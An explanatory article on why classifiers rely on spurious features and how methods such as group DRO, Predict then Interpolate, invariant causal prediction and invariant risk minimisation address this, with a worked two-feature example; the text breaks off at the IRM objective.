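# Spurious features and stable classifiers: contrasting data environments and minimising worst-case risk across clusters

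## Stable features, spurious features and the risks a classifier minimises

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "camel" or "cow". In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the function's parameters until its answers fit a set of labelled examples. Suppose most camels in the examples stand on sand and most cows on grass. The rule "sand means camel, grass means cow" then fits most of the examples, although it ignores the animal. A classifier that has learned this rule works well on more photographs of the same kind but makes mistakes when the backgrounds change, such as labelling a cow on a beach as a camel.

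When a classifier has to tell cows from camels, the background of the photograph is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this example as a thought experiment, but some real evidence supports it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. For a cow on a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside picture, none of the top five labels named an animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal".

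The same paper has better evidence than those three pictures, from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other images from those locations and on images from nine new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at the original locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. The background is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since a cropped image keeps the lighting and camera angle of its location.

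Backgrounds are only one kind of spurious feature. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, infrequent words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data among the shortcuts that models exploit, and describes reliance on shortcuts as quite common across benchmarks.

Many remedies rely on the fact that data collected in different circumstances often differ in how strongly a spurious feature correlates with the label, which can help identify the feature. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Predict then Interpolate*, use this difference to group examples within a single task. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, apply what they learn on one task to another. Both methods then train the classifier to do well on its worst group instead of on average.

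### Loss, environments and features

A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Training normally uses the cross-entropy loss because it varies smoothly with the classifier's parameters. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. The risk of a classifier is its average loss over some distribution of examples.

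A classifier's risk depends on the distribution of the data. Low risk on the training distribution suggests that the classifier will do well on new examples from that distribution, but under distribution shift it meets data from a different one. Often the new data contains the same kinds of examples in different proportions. For instance, the training data may already include some cows on beaches, and the new data has a larger share of them.

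An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of circumstances, such as one hospital, place or period. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries. In the first, 80% of the cow photographs show green pastures, and in the second 90% do. The background predicts the label well in the pooled data, but comparing the two countries shows that the strength of this link varies, which is a reason to distrust it.

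A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) states formally that the distribution of the label given $X_S$, the causally relevant part of the input, does not vary between environments. An unstable feature is one whose correlation with the label varies between environments.

Whether a feature counts as stable or spurious depends on the environments being compared. If 90% of the cows had stood on grass in both countries, comparing the two would reveal no difference. Grass would count as stable, even though it would still be useless for recognising cows on a beach.

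The word "spurious" is harder to pin down, because authors define it in ways that do not quite coincide:

- For Arjovsky and colleagues a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.
- *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has in mind a statistical link between a feature and the task that is not causal.
- In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) the criterion is irrelevance: the pattern predicts the label in the training data but plays no part in the function that the classifier should learn.

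Defining a spurious feature as one that is irrelevant to the task or as one whose relation to the label varies across environments gives the same answer for cows and grass, but not in every case. If grass appeared behind exactly 90% of cows in every environment, it would be irrelevant but stable. A cough is relevant to whether a patient has tuberculosis, but its relation to the label is unstable because the share of coughing patients who have the disease is higher in a chest clinic than in a general practice.

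The irrelevance criterion seems the most useful of the three because it separates what people want from what the data can show. By this criterion, a feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. Contrasting environments can reveal such a feature only if it is also unstable.

The phrase "as people intend it" matters in that definition because the same feature can be spurious for one task and stable for another. In a set of digit images where each digit tends to have its own colour, colour is spurious if the task is to name the digit, and shape is spurious if the task is to name the colour. Bao and colleagues use this case to argue that inputs and labels alone may not contain enough information to distinguish stable features from spurious ones, which matters most for methods that have no environments to compare.

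### The average and the worst case

Standard training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

To see what the average hides, we split the data into groups and measure the risk on each separately. Commonly, each combination of label and spurious feature is a group, so two animals and two backgrounds give four groups. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. If $R_g(f)$ is the risk on group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's share of the data, the average risk is $\sum_g p_g R_g(f)$, so a small group has little effect on it. In Waterbirds, a data set of birds on water and land backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that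 got all 56 wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

The worst-case objective drops the shares and looks only at the group with the highest risk:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; R_g(f)$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula from a more general problem. Nobody knows the distribution on which people will use the classifier, so distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the risk under the worst distribution in a chosen set. A very broad set can produce an overly pessimistic model, which performs worse because it is trained to guard against distributions that will never occur. Sagawa and colleagues therefore include only mixtures of the groups in the set, and their method is called group DRO.

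A mixture takes a share $q_g$ of its examples from each group, where the shares are at least zero and add up to 1. There are infinitely many mixtures, but checking the groups one by one is enough. The risk under a mixture $Q$ is a weighted average of the group risks, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_g q_g R_g(f) \;\le\; \max_g R_g(f)$$

A mixture that consists entirely of the worst group reaches this bound. The risk is a linear function of the shares, so its maximum over all mixtures is at a corner, where one share is 1 and the others are 0. For example, if two groups have risks of 0.1 and 0.6, an even mixture has a risk of 0.35, and moving weight to the second group raises the risk steadily to 0.6.

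A low worst-case risk across the groups guarantees a low risk under any change in their proportions, but not under changes inside a group. For example, a classifier trained on birds against water and land backgrounds has no guarantee for birds on snow. Arjovsky and colleagues set a higher target, the maximum risk over all environments that could arise, including those for which no data exist. Nobody can compute that maximum from a training set, so in practice the classifier's performance depends heavily on whether the data it is later used on are a mixture of the available groups.

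Minimising the maximum risk across groups can let one group with very noisy labels dominate training, because that group's risk is high whatever the classifier does. One variant that Arjovsky and colleagues discuss subtracts a baseline from each environment's risk before taking the maximum. Optimising the worst-case objective in a large neural network is a separate problem.

### A two-feature example

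Bao and colleagues illustrate their 2021 method on an artificial data set small enough to work through by hand. Each example has two features and a label, all of them 0 or 1, and comes about in three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to get $x_1$, the stable feature.
2. Set the label $y$ equal to $x_1$ with probability 0.8, and to the opposite value otherwise.
3. Set $x_2$, the unstable feature, equal to $y$ with probability 1.0 in environment $E_1$ and 0.9 in environment $E_2$, and to the opposite value otherwise.

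The task is to predict $y$ from $x_1$ alone. The published example stops at these two environments. To show what happens after a shift, we can add a test environment, not part of the paper, in which $x_2$ equals $y$ with probability only 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities gives the make-up of each environment:

| Which features equal the label | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
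| Only $x_1$ | 0 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The rule "answer $x_1$" has an error rate of 0.2 in all three environments. The rule "answer $x_2$" has an error rate of 0 in $E_1$, 0.1 in $E_2$ and 0.9 in the test environment, which is far worse than tossing a coin. ERM on equal amounts of data from $E_1$ and $E_2$ selects the second rule, because its average error on that data is 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the first.

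Minimising the worst-case risk still selects $x_2$ if we take the two environments as the groups, because the higher of its two errors is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for $x_1$. We can explain this with the mixture argument. In any mixture of $E_1$ and $E_2$, the feature $x_2$ equals the label between 90% and 100% of the time, but in the test environment it does so only 10% of the time. More generally, Bao and colleagues point out that an unstable feature that correlates positively with the label in every training environment also does so in every mixture of them.

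We can instead group the examples by whether $x_2$ equals $y$. Answering $x_2$ gives an error of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Answering $x_1$ gives an error of 0.2 in both, because $x_2$ depends on $x_1$ only through the label. Minimising the worst-case error now selects $x_1$. No other rule based on the two features has a lower worst-case error, since the errors of any such rule on the two groups add up to at least 0.4. The test environment is a mixture of these groups, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so the error of $x_1$ there is also guaranteed to be at most 0.2.

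The objective was the same both times, and only the groups changed. However, the second grouping requires someone to know what $x_2$ is and record its value for each example. Bao and colleagues note that on real data, identifying and annotating such a feature can cost as much as annotating the label.

### The data sets

Five data sets recur in experiments on these methods. In Colored MNIST, BeerReview and Waterbirds, researchers added the spurious feature and know how strong it is, while in CelebA and ASK2ME the correlations were already in the data.

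- Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the original by Arjovsky and colleagues the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped and a colour that matches the label in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments and in 10% at test; Bao and colleagues extended it to ten labels.
- BeerReview consists of written beer reviews, with a positive or negative label for the look, aroma or palate of the beer. To each review Bao and colleagues append an artificial token that agrees with the label with probability 0.9 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0.1 at test.
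- Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, asks whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, while the validation and test sets divide each kind equally between water and land.
- CelebA holds photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues predict whether the hair is blond or dark and treat gender as the spurious feature, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
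- ASK2ME is a collection of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, with 17 yes-or-no attributes that each record the presence of a disease. The task is to decide whether an abstract is informative about the risk of cancer for people who carry a gene mutation, and Bao and colleagues use the breast cancer attribute to split the data into two environments.

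## Why average-risk training relies on spurious features, and how to detect it

In the two-feature example, ERM relies more on the unstable feature $x_2$ because it equals the label in 95% of the pooled data from $E_1$ and $E_2$, compared with 80% for $x_1$.

A classifier can use both features at once. The best way to combine them is to weight each by its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

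$$x_2:\; \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad\qquad x_1:\; \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39$$

We can add these weights because the two labels are equally common and the features are independent given the label. If both features point to label 1, the total is 4.33, which corresponds to a probability of 98.7%. If they conflict, the weight for $x_2$ is larger by 1.56, so the label it points to gets a probability of 82.6%. Counting gives the same figure because only $x_2$ is right in 19% of the pool and only $x_1$ in 4%, and 19 out of 23 is 82.6%.

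The classifier with the lowest average risk therefore always gives the same answer as $x_2$, so its accuracy falls from 95% in training to 10% in the test environment, where $x_1$ alone would still score 80%. It is also overconfident in the test environment, giving the wrong label a probability of 98.7% in the 18% of examples where both features indicate that label.

Collecting more data from $E_1$ and $E_2$ would not help, since this is already the best possible classifier for that mixture. On new data from the same mixture, ignoring $x_2$ would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which relying on the spurious feature can lower the loss on test data from the training distribution.

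If $x_2$ matched the label only 75% of the time, its weight would fall to 1.10. The classifier would then follow $x_1$ even when the two features disagreed, although $x_2$ would still change the predicted probabilities.

### A preference for simple features

This calculation does not explain every failure, because in many tasks the stable feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the bird determines the label in Waterbirds, and hair colour does in CelebA. The best classifier for the training distribution does not need the background or gender, but networks trained by ERM still rely on them. The cause must be how training selects among the many classifiers that fit the training data.

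Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on spurious features to a preference for simple features. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. In one of their data sets, each of the 50 coordinates predicts the label perfectly. A single cut along the first coordinate separates the two classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five regions, so separating them takes four cuts.

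To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced some of them with random values, which breaks their link to the label. Randomising the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex ones together made no difference, even in a version with 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the simple one was gone.

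The same thing happened with images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the complex coordinates still allowed 100%. The networks reached only 94–95% on test data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Preferring the simple feature therefore lowers accuracy on the training distribution itself, which never happens in the two-feature example.

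All of this data is artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the earlier experiments used artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Puli and colleagues object that a preference for simple features describes only early training and does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives a partial answer. It analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, which updates the parameters in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. The label depends on whether two coordinates of the input have the same value, so neither is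 informative alone. A third, spurious coordinate equals the label in most examples.

The network learns the third coordinate, the shortcut, first and exponentially fast. The loss on the majority examples is then so low that they hardly change the parameters, and the weights for the true rule stay small. As the number of dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even when there is enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

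However, the proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. For a fixed share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, the paper has only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a different simplified model that the spurious feature is faster to learn early in training if it is both frequent and stronger than the intended one.

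The amount of data may matter as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is $L$, the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus $D$, the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly, times the number of examples $N$. From this we can work out when a complex robust rule becomes cheaper than a simple spurious one:

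$$N > \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{robust}}}$$

For instance, if the robust rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch comes at 100,000 examples. The theory also predicts that, with still more data, a network may switch again, from the robust rule to complicated cues that reveal the environment, if those cues predict the training labels better. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a version of Colored MNIST with added watermarks followed the predicted sequence.

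The formula implies a switch to the robust rule only when that rule predicts the training labels better. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ is as simple as $x_1$ and predicts better, so no amount of data would cause the switch. The noisy-coordinate experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the complex rule was better and the sample was large enough to learn it. The sample may still have been below the threshold, or real networks may not compress as well as the theory assumes.

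### Margins, skewed data and memorised examples

Three other accounts start from the known result that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly. If we code the labels $y$ as $-1$ and $1$ and classify by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the margin of an example is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is right. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm $\|w\|$ that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

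Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a data set with one feature that always equals the label and a spurious feature that equals it only most of the time. The max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, however strong its correlation with the label. The paper then identifies two properties of real data that change this result.

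They call one of them a geometric skew. On real images, fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the norm needed to fit all the examples with the stable features alone, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the smaller norm needed to fit just the minority. It is then cheaper to let the spurious feature handle the majority and use the stable features mainly for the minority. With $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and a spurious feature of $\pm 1$, its weight satisfies

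$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the minority is very small and $r = 0.04$, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. If the groups are nearly balanced and $r = 0.9$, it is at most 0.11.

The other property, a statistical skew, concerns how long training takes. At the start every example has about the same influence, so the first step pushes the spurious feature's weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of examples in which the feature agrees with the label. Later steps can undo this push, but very slowly. After $t$ steps the feature's relative contribution shrinks roughly as $1/\ln t$, so the contribution left after a thousand steps would not halve until about step one million.

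To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one where the spurious feature matched the label and one where it opposed the label, then duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the training process. Networks trained on the unbalanced version were less robust, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

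They also prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks when neither skew is present. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

Memorisation is another way to fit the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, study overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example. Such a model can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the exceptions from their random details. Memorising more exceptions takes larger weights, so training tends to favour the solution with fewer of them. Among 1,000 pooled examples of the two-feature data, using $x_2$ as the prediction leaves about 50 exceptions, while using $x_1$ leaves about 200.

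To test this, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the model while giving each group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group in the test set, compared with more than 60% for networks large enough to reach zero training error. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best overparameterised model. Average error, however, fell as model size increased.

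Without extra weight on minority groups, the worst-group error was high at every model size, so these figures don't show that large models cause the problem. Large models stop the reweighting from working, because once a model fits every training example, the max-margin solution is the same whatever the weights.

Further experiments on synthetic data support the memorisation account. Increasing model size no longer did harm when the groups were equally large or when noise replaced the spurious feature. On CelebA, discarding majority examples until all groups were the same size left only 3.4% of the data, and a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

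In that synthetic data the stable feature is noisy, so even the ideal classifier would partly rely on the spurious one. Puli and colleagues remove this complication by making the stable feature equal the label exactly. Their spurious feature is $\pm 10$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and they add 298 dimensions of pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 epochs, or passes through the data, did not help.

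This happens because a small weight on a feature of size 10 already produces a large margin. In the first step of training, the spurious weight moves eight times as far as the stable one, and because it is multiplied by the feature's size, its effect on the output is 80 times as large. The model then uses the noise dimensions to fit the exceptions, which raises their margins much more than it disturbs those of other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the stable one if the exceptions are few, the noise dimensions are many and the scale is large. Their model has 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so it is not even overparameterised.

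Puli and colleagues' remedy is also a test of the theory. A classifier that relies on a perfect stable feature gives every example the same margin, while one that uses the spurious feature gives smaller margins to examples where that feature points to the wrong label. They therefore tried four loss functions that penalise large margins. All four raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 5 to 10 percentage points on Waterbirds, CelebA and a data set of online comments. Each result is an average of only two runs, and ERM's accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

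They also found that the worst-group accuracy of ERM on CelebA changed by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, and suggest that large values keep the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also finds that large learning rates help, but observes a different process. On Colored MNIST, a network gradually came to rely on colour until a large update reset this reliance, presumably after the network misclassified images whose colour did not match the digit. Both explanations could be right.

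*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tests the role of scale more directly by adding a spurious pixel to images of digits and varying its brightness. SGD did better than Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at a more even pace, when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. A bias towards dominant features therefore helps when the dominant feature is the stable one, contrary to earlier claims that it always hurts in these settings.

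Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains why classifiers fail under spurious correlations, and the later work supports this. In all of these accounts, the spurious feature is the easier way to fit most of the data, but the reason may be its simplicity, its size or the small number of exceptions. Training can therefore produce an unstable classifier even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly. A network that relies on the spurious feature may still encode the stable one in its inner layers, as Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *HSFM*.

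### Three checks for a suspected feature

Average accuracy on held-out data usually doesn't reveal the problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set. In the two-feature example, accuracy on held-out data from $E_1$ and $E_2$ would still be 95%. If we suspect a particular feature, we can learn more from the following three checks, done in order.

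**1. Tabulate accuracy by label and suspected feature.** For the pooled two-feature data, the table looks like this:

| Label $y$ | Feature $x_2$ | Share of the data | Accuracy of the ERM classifier | Accuracy of answering $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 100% | 80% |

The ERM classifier is correct exactly when $x_2$ agrees with $y$. The accuracies in the table should come from held-out examples, because an overparameterised model can memorise the minority groups and score 100% on them in training. Those groups are often small, so their measured accuracies are imprecise.

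Low accuracy on a minority group does not prove that a classifier relies on a spurious feature either. Photographs of cows on beaches might be harder to classify for another reason, such as the cows being further away, and Sagawa and colleagues mention that one group can have noisier labels than another.

**2. We can alter only that feature and count the changed predictions.** Flipping $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed changes every prediction of the ERM classifier and none of the predictions of a classifier that outputs $x_1$. This is much better evidence that a classifier relies on the feature, because nothing else about the example changes.

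If we cannot flip a feature, we can randomise it, as Shah and colleagues did. Randomising $x_2$ lowers the ERM classifier's accuracy from 95% to 50%, but randomising $x_1$ leaves it at 95%.

It is difficult to alter only one thing in a photograph. Pasting an animal onto a new background may leave visible edges or mismatched lighting, and the classifier could be reacting to those. Recording the probabilities also helps, because a count of changed answers can miss a weaker dependence. If $x_2$ agreed with the label 75% of the time, flipping it would change no answers but would still shift the log-odds by 2.2. This check cannot show whether the feature is spurious, since altering the animal itself should change the prediction too.

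**3. See how well the feature alone predicts the label.** In the pooled data, $x_2$ alone gives 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For images, we could train a small classifier on the backgrounds with the animals masked out. High accuracy shows that the feature could help a classifier predict the label, but not that any particular classifier uses it.

A high score does not show that the feature is spurious either, because a good stable feature also scores well. Repeating the check in each environment is more informative, because the score of $x_2$ differs between $E_1$ and $E_2$ while that of $x_1$ does not. However, this would still miss a spurious feature that is stable across environments.

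### A case from chest X-rays

Delzer and Bender describe a well-known real example from medical imaging, in which a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays based its predictions on markers in the images instead of on the lungs. The markers differed between hospitals, and so did the share of patients with pneumonia, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

The same three checks apply here. A table of accuracy by diagnosis and hospital should show missed cases at hospitals where pneumonia is rare and false alarms at those where it is common. Covering the marker, or replacing it with one from another hospital, should change some predictions. Finally, the hospital's name alone should predict the diagnosis better than a guess based on the overall share of patients with pneumonia.

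It would also help to evaluate the network within each hospital separately. If all images from a hospital carry the same marker, the marker cannot distinguish that hospital's sick patients from its healthy ones. A network that used only the marker would therefore do no better than chance there, but results pooled across hospitals would hide this failure.

Covering the marker might not be enough, because less visible features can still indicate where an image came from. Delzer and Bender also mention networks that "detected" cancer from staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory, which run through the whole image.

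All three checks require someone to suspect the right feature first. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) can suggest candidates. It clusters similar heat maps, which show the parts of each image that contributed to the prediction. A person looks through the clusters for one where the prediction depends on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups very small, which is also when a person is most likely to overlook the feature.

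## Choosing data environments and learning what stays the same across them

In the two-feature example, the difference between $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the only evidence in the data that $x_2$ is less reliable than $x_1$. A split into environments is therefore useful if the unstable correlation differs between the environments while the stable one stays the same.

### What makes a split useful

Splitting a data set at random fails the first requirement, because both halves follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often destroy useful environments by shuffling their data. The handwritten digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. As a result, researchers can't use those sets to check which patterns hold across writers.

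Splitting on the wrong variable fails the second requirement. Suppose we pool $E_1$ and $E_2$ and split the pool by the value of $x_2$. The stable feature $x_1$ then looks unstable, because examples with $x_1 = 1$ have label 1 in 98.7% of cases where $x_2 = 1$ but in 17.4% where $x_2 = 0$.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a rule that excludes this split. It is safe to split on a variable that the label does not influence, directly or indirectly, for example because the variable precedes the label in time. Here the label influences $x_2$, which is generated by copying the label with occasional errors.

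Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* that the environment also must not affect the label directly. If two hospitals apply different criteria for pneumonia, the same X-ray can have a different label in each, and no feature of the lungs has a stable relation to the diagnosis. An unmeasured cause of the label that varies between the hospitals creates the same problem.

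A change in label frequencies can also be enough. Suppose $x_1$ still matches the label in 80% of the examples with each label, but only 10% of examples have label 1. The chance that an example with $x_1 = 1$ has label 1 then falls from 80% to 31%. Real splits often have this flaw. When Bao and colleagues divided CelebA by gender, 24% of the women had blond hair, compared with 2% of the men.

The size of the difference between environments also matters. Bao and colleagues tested this on the beer reviews, where an artificial token agrees with the label at a rate they can set. Their method, Predict then Interpolate (PI), groups one environment's examples by whether a classifier trained on another environment gets them wrong. They used PI to train classifiers on 45 pairs of environments with agreement rates between 0.80 and 0.89. Accuracy on the aroma task was higher when the two rates were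 further apart and when the token agreed with the label less often overall.

Sampling noise is probably part of the reason. The difference between 0.80 and 0.89 reaches twice its standard error with about 130 reviews per environment, but the difference between 0.80 and 0.81 needs about 12,600.

If the two rates were identical, there would be no signal, and Bao and colleagues reason that the distinction between stable and unstable would be undefined. They do not seem to have measured this case, since ten rates spaced 0.01 apart already give 45 pairs of different rates.

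### Why the environments cannot serve as the groups

The existing environments $E_1$ and $E_2$ are a poor choice of groups for group DRO because, as we saw, minimising the worst error rate over them selects $x_2$.

The same happens with cross-entropy loss and a classifier that can weight both features. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, minimising the worst-case risk over environments amounts to minimising a weighted average of their risks. This remains true if we subtract a baseline from each risk. In any weighted average of $E_1$ and $E_2$, $x_2$ equals the label at least 90% of the time. Its log-odds weight is therefore at least $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$, compared with 1.39 for $x_1$.

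Here the worst environment is always $E_2$, so group DRO finds the classifier that is best for $E_2$ alone. When the features conflict, this classifier gives the label indicated by $x_2$ a probability of 69%, compared with 83% under ERM. It is less overconfident than the ERM classifier but predicts the same labels.

The weight on $x_2$ can reach zero only if some mixture of the environments has $x_2$ equal to the label exactly half the time, which requires at least one environment where they match in 50% of cases or fewer. If they matched in 70% of cases in one environment, the classifier would follow $x_1$ when the two features disagree, but $x_2$ would still change its probabilities. But if the correlation is positive in one environment and negative in another, the environments can serve as groups.

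Bao and colleagues ran group DRO on the beer reviews with one group for each combination of environment and label. When they used validation data from the training environments, group DRO's test accuracy was 62.8% for look, 53.4% for aroma and 46.4% for palate. ERM scored 61.0%, 52.0% and 46.7%, and guessing would give 50%.

### Testing sets of variables for invariance

Another approach is to search for invariance directly. Peters and colleagues call their method invariant causal prediction. It assumes that some set of variables $S^*$ determines the label in the same way in every environment, apart from noise whose distribution is also the same. The direct causes of the label form such a set if no environment intervenes on the label itself. The method has three steps:

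1. For every subset of the variables, test whether one regression of the label on that subset holds in all environments. A fast version fits the regression to the pooled data, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return only the variables that belong to all of the kept subsets.

If each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that all the returned variables belong to $S^*$. This is because $S^*$ passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, the variables common to all passing subsets must belong to it. This guarantee doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments.

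The two-feature example has four subsets. With unlimited data, comparing one probability for each is enough:

| Subset | Share with label 1 among | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all examples | 50% | 50% | keep |
| $x_1$ | examples with $x_1=1$ | 80% | 80% | keep |
| $x_2$ | examples with $x_2=1$ | 100% | 90% | reject |
| Both | examples with $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ | 0% | 31% | reject |

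The method correctly rejects both subsets that contain $x_2$, but it also keeps the empty set, which shares no variables with any other subset, so it returns no variables. An environment in which $x_1$ equals 1 in 80% of examples would fix this. Label 1 would then occur in 68% of those examples, so the test would reject the empty set and the method would return $x_1$.

Adding environments never shrinks the set of variables the method can identify, and with only one environment it can identify none. This is a formal version of the "no signal" argument by Bao and colleagues.

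Returning nothing is sensible for avoiding false causal claims, but it does not give us a classifier. For prediction, we can instead use the kept subset that predicts the label best, which is $x_1$ here. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) lists this among its methods for cases where the causal structure is unknown.

The main limitation is the number of subsets to search, which doubles with each extra variable and exceeds a billion at 30 variables. Images pose a deeper problem, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, because the causes of a label are things in the world, not individual pixels.

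### Learning an invariant representation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the features instead of choosing among given ones. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The objective has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every environment } e$$

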